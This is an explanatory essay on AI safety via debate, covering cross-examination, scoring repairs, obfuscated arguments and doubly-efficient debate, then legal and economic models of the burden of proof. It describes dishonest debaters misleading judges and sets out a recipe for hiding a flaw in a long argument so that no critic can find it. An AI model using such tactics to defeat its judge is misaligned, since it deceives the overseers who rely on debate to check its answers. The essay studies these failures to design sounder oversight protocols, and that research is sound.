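2. Later, the opponent puts a question about the claim to the copy, such as whether "the iceberg" includes the air.
3. The copy answers without having seen anything that happened after the claim.
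4. The opponent may repeat the question, perhaps ten times, and can show the judge any of the answers.

Under ordinary questioning, a debater can see which half of the argument is under attack and choose the meaning that protects it, but the copy has to choose without knowing. If it says that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the opponent attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it includes the air, the opponent points out that the air escapes rather than sinking lower. If the copy answers at random, repeated questions produce a contradiction that the opponent can show to the judge. The opponent can also cite the copy's refusal to commit to a meaning if the debater later relies on the claim.

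Human debaters cannot be copied, so the team devised two substitutes. In one, the debaters return to the earlier point and replay the debate if an answer is surprising. In the other, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the original claim answers the question.

Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but they give no measurement. In theory, it extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions would take exponentially long to write out and check. It also keeps the roles symmetric, since each debater can question the other. Vague claims alone are therefore not a reason to give debaters different duties.

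### Payments and probabilities

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) lists several further repairs. Some dishonest debaters made only true claims that were misleading together, which left the opponent with no false claim to attack. The team therefore added the question "Given these claims, which answer is better?" to every round, so that the opponent could attack the answer to that question instead.

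Other debaters kept the discussion going in circles by raising the same point whenever they could choose the topic, so the team began deducting a small part of a debater's score each time it chose. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can lose points several times, expose the mistake, and gain back more than it lost, while a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points without finding a mistake.

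Probabilities required a change in scoring. Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whichever estimate came closer to what happened, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The team switched to a logarithmic score. With natural logarithms, the dishonest debater scores 0.02 more than the honest one when the event happens and 5.3 less when it doesn't, or about 0.09 less on average.

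### Obfuscated arguments

The payment rule assumes that the honest debater knows where the mistake is. In late 2019, while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes, Barnes found a case where this was false. She was confident that, without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both pipes, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, seemed to show that one jet would go farther. She was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not find the error.

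Barnes and Christiano coined the term "obfuscated argument" for an argument that both debaters know is flawed, although neither can feasibly locate the flaw. In their simplest example, which comes from cryptography, *N* is the product of two secret primes, each about 300 digits long, and a dishonest debater claims that *N* is prime. If that were false, *N* would have a factor between 2 and its square root, so the debater divides this range into two intervals and asserts that neither contains a factor. The opponent picks an interval to attack, the debater splits it again, and they continue until a single number is left, which the judge can test by division.

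The opponent can quickly establish that the claim is false. If an odd number *N* is prime, dividing 2^(*N*−1) by *N* leaves a remainder of 1. For *N* = 91, the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime. The calculation does not reveal the factors, 7 and 13. The Miller-Rabin test refines the same idea and is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this test when they explain the example in the prover-estimator paper.

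With 91, the opponent can also find the false interval. The square root is about 9.5, so the intervals are 2 to 5 and 6 to 9, and a few divisions show that 7 is a factor. With the 600-digit number, finding the false interval every time would mean factoring *N*, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. An opponent who guesses has to choose correctly roughly a thousand times in a row. After one wrong guess, every remaining assertion is true, so the judge's final check favours the liar.

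Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat a real debate, because an honest debater could explain to the judge that testing for primes is much easier than factoring. They were more worried by a general recipe for hiding a flaw. To defend a false claim *F*, a debater picks a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts:

- *A* is true.
- If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

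If *A* is false, the first assertion is wrong. If *A* is true, the second is wrong, because *F* is false. Someone who doesn't know whether *A* is true cannot tell which assertion to attack. The debater can split each assertion again in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, of which exactly one is false, so checking one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

Honest arguments can be just as long. Two honest argument trees for the physics problems had about 30 claims each, even with less than half of the tree filled in. Where the debaters disagreed about a final claim, their probabilities differed at most by roughly 100% to 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which is difficult for a layperson. In both kinds of debate, the judge sees a long argument that one debater trusts and the other suspects has a hidden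 mistake.

There is little evidence that people can construct obfuscated arguments at will. Barnes and Christiano believed they could do so for every physics problem they were studying, but when a reader of their post asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was "Not systematically". Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown the effect by experiment and had mostly judged the arguments by eye. Some later work expresses more certainty. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats obfuscated arguments as the main way a debate could miss an error that the full argument would expose. That is a sensible priority for a safety case, and the factoring example shows that the problem is possible in principle, but nobody has measured how often it would arise in ordinary debates.

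### What the critic has to show

Under the 2019 rules, if a debater made an argument and the opponent couldn't exhibit a flaw, the judge was to assume that the argument was correct. This puts a burden on the critic that honesty cannot discharge. In the factoring debate, the critic is right, knows it, and loses. Appointing a critic is therefore not enough, because the verdict also depends on what the rules require the critic to show:

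| The critic wins by showing | Long argument with a hidden flaw | Long argument that is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Which step is wrong | Accepted | Accepted |
| Only that some step could be wrong | Rejected | Rejected |
| Independent evidence that the conclusion is false | Rejected, if the judge can assess the evidence | Accepted |

Suppose a patch of several thousand lines fails an overall test, but nobody can find the faulty line. If the reviewer must name the line to reject the patch, a known bug goes into the product. If the reviewer only has to say that a long patch might contain a mistake, no long patch will ever be accepted. Allowing the failed test as grounds for rejection keeps this patch out without ruling out every long patch.

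Independent evidence is not always so easy to judge. In the pipe problem, the point about perpetual motion was such evidence, but the team was reluctant to depend on it. The judge would have had to weigh one large argument against another, which recursion was supposed to avoid. In the factoring debate, the liar can reply that the proof behind the primality test must contain a mistake somewhere.

Rules can also require too much of the proposer. In another of Kovařík and Carey's examples, the question is whether every item on a list of facts is true, and the judge initially considers each item equally likely to be true or false. Suppose all twelve items on the list are true, but the proposer only has time to establish eight. The judge then gives the right answer a probability of (1/2)^4, or about 6%, even though the critic has proved nothing and only had to avoid confirming the other four.

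### Writing out the whole argument

The first theoretical answer to obfuscation gives the proposer more to do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) has the proposer write out every step of the argument in a form that a person could check. The critic names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The proposer wins if that step is correct, and otherwise the critic wins.

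An honest proposer wins because every step is correct, whichever one the critic names. An honest critic can find the first error by redoing the written steps in order. If solving the problem takes *T* steps, either honest debater needs time roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge's work on the disputed step barely grows with the length of the argument. The method is called "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge can do their jobs with a reasonable amount of work.

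The critic still has to locate the flaw, but this is now a fair requirement. A debater defending the false claim that *N* is prime by ruling out factors would have to write out a division for each of about 10^300 candidates, which is impossible. Showing that *N* is not prime takes only the steps of a primality test.

People don't always agree on whether a step is correct, so a second version of the protocol has the proposer predict how raters will vote. In a review of studies on caffeine and learning, for example, the proposer might leave out one study and predict that three-quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in its method. If the critic disputes the prediction, raters judge the study, and the proposer wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

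This version works only when small errors in such predictions cannot change the conclusion much. An average over many people meets this condition, but whether an odd or even number of them said yes does not. The number of ratings needed also depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to these errors, not on the length of the argument. With the constants printed in the proof, even a very insensitive conclusion would need about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The proof was meant to show that a limit exists, and a practical version would need a far lower one.

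Both versions depend on a capable critic. After training, developers are supposed to trust the proposer's answer unless the critic objects, so they will accept a wrong answer if the critic is too weak to notice the error or does not report it. *How to Avoid Debate*, a 2026 paper, questions the assumption that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful, and develops proofs that need only one model.

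The main burden is on the proposer, who must produce the full argument even though the judge will read almost none of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in the prover-estimator paper that a programmer submitting a patch would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Some knowledge may be impossible to write down like this. An experienced physicist may trust a method because it has worked on hundreds of problems, and a model may rely on patterns from its entire training data.

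*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about the same work, explains why losing recursion adds so much work. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10,000 steps, each of which would take 10,000 steps to explain to a person. The full argument has 100 million steps. In a recursive debate, the proposer would write its own 10,000 steps and then explain only the one that the critic disputes, for a total of 20,000. But if the critic knows that one of the 10,000 steps is wrong but not which one, it may have to ask for an explanation of every step, which would bring the total back to about 100 million.

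The post also explores keeping recursion but changing what the critic has to show. The critic multiplies two primes of its own choosing and asks a fresh copy of the proposer about the factors of the result, instead of finding the false interval. Because the critic knows the answer, it can expose a proposer that only pretends it can tell which intervals are empty. This works for factoring, but for some problems built from cryptographic hash functions (which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse), the critic cannot feasibly create a suitable question with a known answer. The copy might also say that it doesn't know, and the critic would then have to show that the test question was as hard as the original. Prover-estimator debate instead lets the critic express its doubt as probabilities, without having to find the flaw.

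## What a burden of proof is and how it is modelled

The burden of proof determines whether a critic must name the faulty step or only raise a doubt about it. Courts face this kind of question in every trial because they have to give a verdict even when the evidence leaves them unsure. But lawyers use "burden of proof" to mean several things, and debate designers who don't separate them may write a rule they didn't intend.

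### A murder trial

Prakken and Sartor (2009), in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, use a simplified law of murder to draw these distinctions. The rule is that intentional killing is murder, with an exception for killing in self-defence.

The burden of production is the duty to bring forward some evidence for a claim before the claim can be considered. In a murder trial, the prosecution has this duty for the killing and the intent. The defence has it for self-defence, since prosecutors cannot anticipate every excuse a defendant might offer. The defence needs only enough evidence for reasonable people to disagree about whether the accused acted in self-defence, such as a witness who says the victim was threatening the accused with a knife. Without such evidence, the judge does not let the jury consider self-defence.

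The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the judge or jury by the end of the trial. A side that has this burden and fails to meet it loses the point. Once the defence has produced its witness, the prosecution has the burden of convincing the jury that the killing was *not* in self-defence.

The standard of proof is how convinced the jury has to be. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, while in a civil case a claim only has to be more probable than not. If the prosecution does not meet the criminal standard, the default verdict is an acquittal. A jury that cannot tell whether the victim threatened the killer has to acquit, even though the defence has not proved there was a threat.

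Prakken and Sartor argue that the burden has not "shifted" to the prosecution, although people often say it has, because the law gave the defence the duty to produce evidence and the prosecution the duty to persuade, and neither duty has moved. In their account, only the tactical burden shifts. It falls on whichever side would probably lose if the trial stopped now. After the knife witness, that is the prosecution, so it calls someone who says the accused had time to run away. The defence then points out that this person is a friend of the victim, and the prosecution has to find stronger evidence.

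In their lecture slides *Burdens of proof and presumptions*, Prakken and Sartor (2018) reduce the three burdens to questions about who loses. The table adds the standard of proof and the default verdict.

| | The question | The answer on self-defence |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of production | Who loses the point if nobody offers evidence on it? | The defence |
| Burden of persuasion | Who loses the point if the evidence is balanced at the end? | The prosecution |
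| Standard of proof | How convinced must the jury be? | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Default verdict | What must the jury decide if the prosecution falls short? | Acquittal |
| Tactical burden | Who would probably lose if the trial stopped now? | Changes as new evidence comes in |

Civil courts usually treat exceptions differently. Someone who sues over a contract must prove that one party made an offer and the other accepted it. A defendant who claims to have been insane at the time must both produce evidence of insanity and persuade the court of it. So when the evidence about an exception is evenly balanced, a criminal court acquits the killer, but a civil court holds the defendant to the contract.

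The defendant has an easier task when disputing the acceptance itself, because the plaintiff must prove it. If two witnesses say they heard the defendant accept, the defendant only has to cast enough doubt on their testimony. The same difference arises in a debate about a patch. A reviewer who calls the author's test unreliable is attacking something the author has to prove, so raising doubt may be enough. A reviewer who says the patch breaks a software licence is raising a separate exception, and the rules must specify who has to prove it.

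### Presumption

A default verdict gives one side what older writers called a presumption. Richard Whately, an Anglican archbishop, gave the classic account in *Elements of Rhetoric*, which had reached its fifth edition by 1836. He called a presumption in favour of a claim a "pre-occupation of the ground", meaning that the claim stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it. This does not mean that the claim is probably true. When a court presumes that a prisoner is innocent, it only requires the accusers to make their case. It does not suppose that most prisoners are innocent, and it does not take this prisoner's innocence for granted, or it would have to release the prisoner at once.

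Whately compared a presumption to a fortress. Troops who could easily hold it may lose if they march out to fight in the open. He argued that someone who faces a completely unsupported accusation should deny it and demand proof. If the accused instead collects what evidence of innocence there is, that evidence will often fall well short of certainty and may even arouse suspicion.

Whately also blamed vague arguments on a failure to notice who had to prove what. A theologian who defended purgatory by appealing to tradition had to show that a tradition about purgatory in particular existed and was strong enough to establish the doctrine. When opponents did not insist on this, the two sides drifted into "vague and interminable disputes" about tradition in general. This is an early version of the idea that a clear burden of proof makes arguments more specific, but Whately relied on his reading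 of religious controversies and did not compare disputes with and without a clear burden.

A presumption can also harm the side it protects. Whately observed that people who grew up taking Christianity for granted had often never asked why they should believe it. When they met objections, they tried to answer every one before looking at the direct arguments for Christianity. A debate judge could make the same mistake by working through a critic's long list of objections before assessing the strength of the proposer's evidence.

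### Commitment stores

Rules about burdens only work if the judge can tell what each side has claimed. In his 1970 book *Fallacies*, the philosopher Charles Hamblin gave each speaker a commitment store, a record of the statements the speaker has made or accepted. Asserting a statement adds it to the store, retracting it removes it, and both speakers can see both stores. A commitment need not be a belief, so nobody has to know what a speaker thinks, which is convenient when the speaker is a language model.

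In *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*, Walton (2011) describes how a listener can challenge a statement *A* by asking "Why *A*?" The speaker may then assert *A*, withdraw *A*, or offer another statement *B* together with "if *B*, then *A*". The first reply lets a speaker answer a challenge by repeating the claim. A later, stricter system by Walton and Erik Krabbe requires at least one argument in the next turn.

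In Walton's main example, Alfred claims that Bob stole Kathy's rake. Dana asks why, and Alfred says that Bob took it from Kathy's yard. Dana asks why again, and Alfred says that Mary saw it happen. Dana objects that Mary has lied before. Alfred then asks Dana to prove that Bob did not steal the rake, instead of defending Mary's reliability. This attempt to shift the burden fails because Dana replies that Bob has a bill of sale. But if Bob had lost the bill of sale, Alfred's question might have drawn attention away from the doubt about Mary. A commitment store would still record Dana's unanswered objection.

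Walton calls the duty to defend a single assertion a local burden. A global burden, which the speakers settle at the start, applies to the whole dispute and determines who has won at the end. *Fallacies* deals mainly with local burdens, which a speaker can have without a global one. For example, Dana has no global duty to prove that Bob is honest, but after mentioning the bill of sale, Dana can expect Alfred to ask for it.

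A commitment store makes repetition pointless, because adding a statement that is already there changes nothing. *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010) describes an approach that goes further, using the burden of proof to restrict what speakers may say next and to test whether the dialogue should end. Software could easily block a repeated sentence, but as Kovařík and Carey point out, a judge is still needed to recognise an old point in new words.

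Vagueness is harder to deal with, because a store records only the wording of a claim. The claim about "the iceberg" in OpenAI's physics debates, for example, would still be ambiguous after it was recorded. The store helps once the opponent asks what the phrase means, because the answer is recorded too, and the debater can change it only by openly retracting it.

Retraction therefore needs rules of its own. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, gives the example of a speaker who agrees that a witness is trustworthy, waits for the other side to build an argument on this, and then withdraws the agreement. Nobody can build a case if speakers can do this freely, but a speaker who never retracts anything cannot learn from a good argument. Krabbe proposes allowing retractions with a small penalty. If a debater withdraws one premise of an argument, the debater also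 loses the premises that depended on it for their relevance.

Suppose a programmer argues that a function is safe because the library sorts its output and the function works on any sorted list. The reviewer challenges the claim that the library sorts its output, and the programmer withdraws it. The claim about sorted lists may well be true, but it no longer supports anything, so the reviewer doesn't have to use a turn challenging it. The programmer can still claim that the function is safe but needs a new argument.

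Krabbe also distinguishes assertions, which a speaker must defend when challenged, from concessions, which the speaker only allows the other side to use. The reviewer can therefore accept the library's documentation for the sake of argument without having to prove it accurate.

These rules do not give every debater a reason to be specific. Walton notes that the best defence in a persuasive dialogue is to commit oneself to as little as possible, so a commitment store on its own rewards a debater for saying little. A debater who has to prove something cannot win that way, because proving it requires making claims. Two programmers defending rival patches both have something to prove, but when one programmer reviews another's patch, only the author does, and the reviewer can stay vague unless the rules also require evidence for objections. This is a good reason to give a critic some burden of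 production, even when the proposer has the burden of persuasion.

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford doubt that local burdens are needed, because a speaker who does not support an assertion already risks failing to persuade. Walton considers this a fair question. For AI debate, the answer depends on the judge. An attentive expert would notice an unsupported claim without any rule, but the judges in OpenAI's free-text debates often lost track of the argument.

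### A model of how a burden decides a dispute

Calegari and Sartor (2020), in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, explain how a burden can settle a dispute that would otherwise be undecided. Their model starts with rules of the form "normally, if these conditions hold, then so does this conclusion". A rule with no conditions can stand for a piece of evidence. Some rules outrank others.

An argument is a chain of such rules, and each earlier stage of the chain is a subargument. Argument *X* attacks argument *Y* if the conclusion of *X* contradicts the conclusion of *Y* or of one of *Y*'s subarguments, unless the part under attack outranks *X*. One argument outranks another if its last rule outranks the other's last rule.

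The model then gives every argument one of three labels:

- IN (accepted) if all its attackers are OUT
- OUT (rejected) if at least one attacker is IN
- UND (undecided) otherwise

When several labellings meet these conditions, Calegari and Sartor use the one with the fewest accepted arguments. Two equally strong arguments with opposite conclusions attack each other. Neither can be accepted until the other is rejected, so both stay undecided.

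Their civil example is a claim of medical malpractice. A patient has suffered harm, and the evidence is balanced on whether the doctor followed the medical guidelines. A doctor who followed them was not negligent, and one who did not follow them was. The doctor is liable for the harm, with an exception for doctors who were not negligent. This gives seven arguments:

- A1: The doctor did not follow the guidelines.
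- A2: Therefore (from A1), the doctor was negligent.
- B1: The doctor followed the guidelines.
- B2: Therefore (from B1), the doctor was not negligent.
- B3: Therefore (from B2), the doctor is not liable.
- C1: The patient suffered harm.
- C2: Therefore (from C1), the doctor is liable.

B3 outranks C2 because the exception takes priority over the rule. Without a burden of persuasion, A1 and B1 block each other, as do A2 and B2, leaving all four undecided. B3 depends on B2, so it is undecided too. Because B3 attacks C2, liability also remains undecided. The court can accept only that the patient suffered harm, which is not enough for a verdict.

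In a second stage, Calegari and Sartor list the conclusions that carry a burden of persuasion. Arguments already labelled IN or OUT keep their labels, and the undecided ones go through the tests in the following table. A "rival" is an argument for the opposite conclusion.

| | Ordinary test | Easier test |
|---|---|---|
| Accept an argument if | Every rival that it does not outrank is OUT, and its immediate subarguments are all IN | The opposite conclusion carries the burden, no rival that outranks it is IN, and none of its immediate subarguments is OUT |
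| Reject an argument if | A rival that outranks it is IN, or an immediate subargument is OUT | Its own conclusion carries the burden, and either a rival that it does not outrank is not OUT or an immediate subargument is not IN |

An argument that passes neither kind of test remains undecided. In effect, doubt counts only against the side with the burden.

Calegari and Sartor follow Italian law and make the doctor prove there was no negligence. A2 now gets the easier test for acceptance. Its rival, B2, does not outrank it, and its subargument, A1, is undecided rather than rejected, so A2 is IN. B2 carries the burden and does not outrank A2, which is IN, so B2 is OUT. B3 loses its support and is OUT as well. C2 then has no surviving rival, so it is IN and the doctor is liable.

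If the patient has to prove negligence instead, the same definitions give the opposite verdict:

| Argument | No burden | Doctor must prove care | Patient must prove negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: guidelines not followed | UND | UND | UND |
| A2: negligent | UND | IN | OUT |
| B1: guidelines followed | UND | UND | UND |
| B2: not negligent | UND | OUT | IN |
| B3: not liable | UND | OUT | IN |
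| C1: harm | IN | IN | IN |
| C2: liable | UND | IN | OUT |

The court still doesn't know whether the doctor followed the guidelines, whichever side has the burden. Calegari and Sartor describe an optional further step for courts that want a consistent story. In this step, when the doctor has the burden, a court that accepts the negligence also accepts that the doctor ignored the guidelines. This would be risky if developers used verdicts as training data, because a claim that nobody proved would be recorded as false.

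*The Burden of Persuasion in Structured Argumentation* (Calegari, Riveret and Sartor, 2021) presents a more cautious version of the model and returns to the murder trial, with balanced evidence on self-defence. The claim that the killer acted in self-defence is accepted in the 2020 model but left undecided in the revised one, where only the murder charge is rejected. The defendant goes free in both, but the revised model represents what the court knows more accurately.

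Neither version includes a standard of proof, since an argument either outranks its rival or doesn't. Prakken and Sartor build the standard into that comparison. Under the civil standard, the balance of probabilities, an argument defeats its rival even if it is only slightly stronger. Under the criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, it does so only if a judge who saw just these two arguments would certainly accept it.

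Prakken and Sartor also had to give up the assumption that one side has the burden throughout. In their basic model, one side must remove every doubt and the other only has to raise one. That works for the murder trial but fails for the contract case, where the plaintiff has to prove acceptance and the defendant has to prove insanity. Their solution, taken from Prakken's earlier work, assigns the burden separately for each claim. A debate protocol could do the same, for example by requiring the author to prove that the patch fixes the bug and the reviewer to prove any claim about licences.

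### How sure the judge should be

Decision theory offers a way to choose the standard of proof. Let *a* be the cost of accepting a wrong claim and *r* the cost of rejecting a right one. If the claim has probability *p*, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *pr*. Accepting is cheaper when

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *r*).

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which matches the civil standard. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

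For the patch, suppose that merging faulty code leads to 45 hours of repairs and rejecting good code leads to 5 hours of unnecessary rewriting. The threshold is then 45/50, or 90%. In the earlier example, a quotation from the library's documentation made the judge 80% confident. At 80%, merging loses 0.2 × 45 = 9 hours on average and rejecting loses 0.8 × 5 = 4 hours, so the engineer should reject the patch. The opponent's failed search raised the judge's confidence to about 94%. Merging then loses about 2.6 hours on average and rejecting about 4.7, so the engineer should merge.

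The higher the threshold, the more the outcome can depend on who has the burden. If the author has to convince the judge to a standard of 90%, the judge merges only patches that are at least 90% likely to be right. If the reviewer has to show to the same standard that a patch is faulty, the judge merges any patch that is more than 10% likely to be right. Whether a patch between those two levels is merged therefore depends on who has the burden. With a standard of 50%, who has the burden would matter only in an exact tie.

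This calculation turns the burden of persuasion and the standard of proof into a single number, but the burden of production does not fit into it. If 95% of an author's earlier patches worked, a judge could start at 95% and accept the next one without any argument. Courts tend to resist this kind of reasoning. For example, the fact that most new cars are coloured is not enough by itself to find that a particular unidentified car was coloured. A developer has another reason to resist it, because an author who can rely on reputation alone has no incentive to supply evidence. A burden of production requires some evidence about the new patch, whatever the author's record.

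The threshold also has to apply to the argument as a whole. If an argument has ten independent subclaims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 60%, yet a judge who checks each subclaim against a 90% threshold would accept the argument. The judge also needs a sensible probability to compare with the threshold. Prakken and Sartor doubt that reliable numbers are usually available in legal disputes. A model can always state a number when asked, but the number may be inaccurate.

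### Objections

A burden of proof adds no information about the dispute. In the malpractice example, moving the burden reverses the verdict even though the evidence stays the same. The usual defence is that a court or an engineer has to decide anyway, and a well-chosen burden leads to the less harmful mistake. A burden may also bring out more information if the debaters know about it in advance, because the side that would lose by default has a reason to look for evidence. Whether it does depends on what evidence exists and how hard it is to find, which economists have studied in models of who should bear the burden.

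A debater can also abuse a burden by demanding a proof that nobody could give. A reviewer might insist that the author show a patch has no bugs of any kind, or might answer every reply with another "why?" Trial lawyers limit the problem by giving the defence the burden of production for exceptions. Similarly, a reviewer could be required to name a specific kind of failure before the author has to rule it out. Walton adds a list of common knowledge that both speakers accept at the start and need not prove, such as that Los Angeles is in California. A standard below certainty also helps, because the author then only has to show that a bug is sufficiently unlikely.

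Courts sometimes also give the burden to whoever can more easily supply the evidence. Calegari and colleagues list this, along with the need to protect weaker parties, as a reason for making one party prove something the other would normally have to prove. A doctor, for example, is likely to know more than the patient about which tests the guidelines required and why some were left out. An author can usually explain a design choice more easily than a reviewer can reconstruct it. But if the reviewer has seen a crash, they can easily supply the input that caused it. This approach doesn't work for an obfuscated argument, because neither debater can locate the flaw.

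A more awkward objection is that the burden may depend on wording. One law might make doctors liable for harm they cause negligently, and another might make them liable for harm they cause unless they took proper care. If every doctor is either negligent or careful, both laws make the same doctors liable. But in civil courts, the claimant usually has to prove the conditions of a rule, and the defendant has to prove the exceptions. So if the evidence about the doctor's care is balanced, the patient loses under the first law and wins under the second. Similarly, asking "Is this patch safe?" may put the burden on the patch's author, while asking "Does this patch have a bug?" may put it on the reviewer.

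Whately knew of a similar problem, in which two presumptions that both sound reasonable put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Someone who wants to abolish a restriction faces a presumption against change, but can reply that every restriction is an evil in itself, so its defenders ought to show that it is necessary.

The formal models deal with this by naming the claim that carries the burden. Calegari and Sartor list "not negligent" as a claim the doctor must prove, so rephrasing the question does not change the verdict. In their model, a claim and its opposite cannot both carry burdens at the same time. Debate designers can likewise write the burden and the default verdict into the judge's instructions, instead of leaving the judge to infer them from the question.

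Someone still has to decide which side bears the burden. Prakken and Sartor (2007), in *Formalising Arguments about the Burden of Persuasion*, provide a logic in which the parties can argue about this, but that argument may itself end in a tie. Courts can then fall back on statutes and precedents. No such authority exists outside the law, and *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) notes that scholars disagree about how far legal methods apply there. Whoever assigns the burden may also favour their own views, as Whately, an archbishop, seems to have done when he decided that anyone who rejected Christianity had to explain how it could have arisen by human means.

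## What economic models and human experiments say about dividing the duties

A burden of proof can bring out new evidence only if the party who bears it can find some. Economists have built models of this problem since the 1980s. In most of them, the parties can hide evidence but cannot forge it, and the judge knows they choose what to show. This makes the judge's task easier than in the cheap-talk model, where debaters can say anything.

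### Five reports and time for two

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, look for the rules that let a busy judge make the fewest mistakes. In one of their examples, which fits their model, Ana and Ben (names added here) disagree about which of two television channels is better. An expert has written one report for each weekday, naming the better channel that day. The right answer is the channel that wins on most days. Ana and Ben have read all five reports, but the judge has read none and has time for only two. Ana can show only reports that favour channel A, and Ben only those that favour channel B.

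The reports can come out in 32 equally likely patterns, and a good rule leads to a wrong verdict in as few of them as possible. Suppose only Ana speaks and wins by showing any two favourable reports. The judge is then wrong in the ten patterns where exactly two reports favour channel A. If the two reports must cover consecutive days, the judge is wrong in only five patterns.

Under the best rule for a single speaker, Ana wins if she shows favourable reports for two of the days from Monday to Wednesday, or for both Thursday and Friday. If three reports favour her, at least two must fall in one of these groups, so she never loses wrongly. She wins wrongly in four cases, one for each pair of reports that the rule accepts.

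If Ana and Ben each show one report at the same time, even the best rule produces five errors on average. If Ana goes first and Ben replies, the best rule produces three. One such rule is:

| Ana shows | Ben wins only by replying with |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Ana wrongly wins if channel A was better only on Monday and Tuesday, or only on Wednesday and Thursday. Ana wrongly loses if it was better only on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. The verdict is right in the other 29 patterns.

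Under the rule, Wednesday's report doesn't count as an answer to Monday's, although it contains as much information as Tuesday's. The rule works because Ben's choice of reply is also evidence. If Ben answers Monday with Wednesday, the judge can infer that Tuesday went to channel A. Ana then needs only one of the two remaining days, so she has a 75% chance of being right. If Ben answers with Tuesday, her chance is only 20%. A judge who just counted one report for each side would miss this difference.

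People seem to share some of this intuition. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students whether Wednesday's or Thursday's report was the better answer to Tuesday's, and 69% chose Wednesday's. In a similar question about education in the world's capitals, half of 38 students chose Manila over Cairo, Brussels and Mexico City as the best answer to bad news from Bangkok. Both surveys were small, and Glazer and Rubinstein said the intuition needed more experiments.

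A real judge would struggle to apply the table. Glazer and Rubinstein therefore considered a rule for the five-cities debate that people could easily state. The opponent must answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one outside the Far East. This rule produces seven errors. Requiring a single speaker to show two cities from the same group produces only four, so adding an opponent makes the verdicts worse if the judge can follow only a simple rule about replies.

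The same paper mentions a debate that never produces an error because it divides the duties. Ana claims that channel A was better on three specific days but shows no reports. Ben wins if he shows that the report for one of those days favours channel B. Otherwise, Ana wins. If Ana has three favourable reports, she can name those days and Ben has nothing to show. If she has fewer, at least one of her claims is false and Ben can prove it. The judge reads at most one report. Glazer and Rubinstein set this debate aside because they wanted to study how arguments and counterarguments relate, but it closely resembles the division between a proposer and a critic.

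It depends on Ben having read everything. Suppose Ben has read each report with probability *q*, and Ana bluffs whenever fewer than three reports are favourable. Ana's list then contains one false claim in ten patterns, two in five patterns and three in one pattern. The expected number of errors is

10(1 − *q*) + 5(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *q*)³.

The judge makes about one error if Ben has a 90% chance of having read each report, and more than six if the chance is 50%. Below about 66%, the judge makes more errors than under the best single-speaker rule. A critic who misses too many flaws is therefore worse than no critic if the judge treats an unchallenged claim as proved. Obfuscated arguments cause an extreme form of this problem.

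### What silence tells the judge

Ana and Ben have read every report, so one of them has nothing to show only when all five favour the other channel. In a real dispute, a party may also have nothing to show because it looked for evidence and found none. When a party stays silent, the judge cannot tell whether it found nothing or is hiding evidence for the other side.

*Centralized vs. Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony* (Kim, 2015) shows how a party's silence can create a burden of proof even when no rule assigns one. Suppose a plaintiff consults an expert who finds evidence 80% of the time, and this evidence points to the right party 90% of the time. The plaintiff will have nothing helpful to show in 92% of cases where the defendant is in the right, but in only 28% of cases where the plaintiff is. A judge who initially thought both sides equally likely to be right should therefore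 be about 77% confident in the defendant if the plaintiff presents nothing.

If the defendant has consulted an equally good expert and is also silent, the two silences cancel out and the judge returns to 50%. Mirrored duties may be a disadvantage here, because the judge would have learned something from the silence if only one side had been required to search. But two searches are more likely than one to turn up something the judge can read.

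*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who listens to two opposed parties with one who investigates alone. Listening to the parties gives strictly better decisions, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are, because the arbitrator can assign the burden of proof effectively and so learn something from a contest that looks inconclusive.

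In an earlier working paper with the same title, Shin (1996) traces the advantage to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last. An example suggests why. Suppose a party never finds proof of a false claim. If it finds proof of a true claim half the time, its silence lowers the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 33%. If it finds proof 90% of the time, its silence lowers that probability to 9%. A well-informed party therefore gives the judge more information both when it speaks and when it stays silent.

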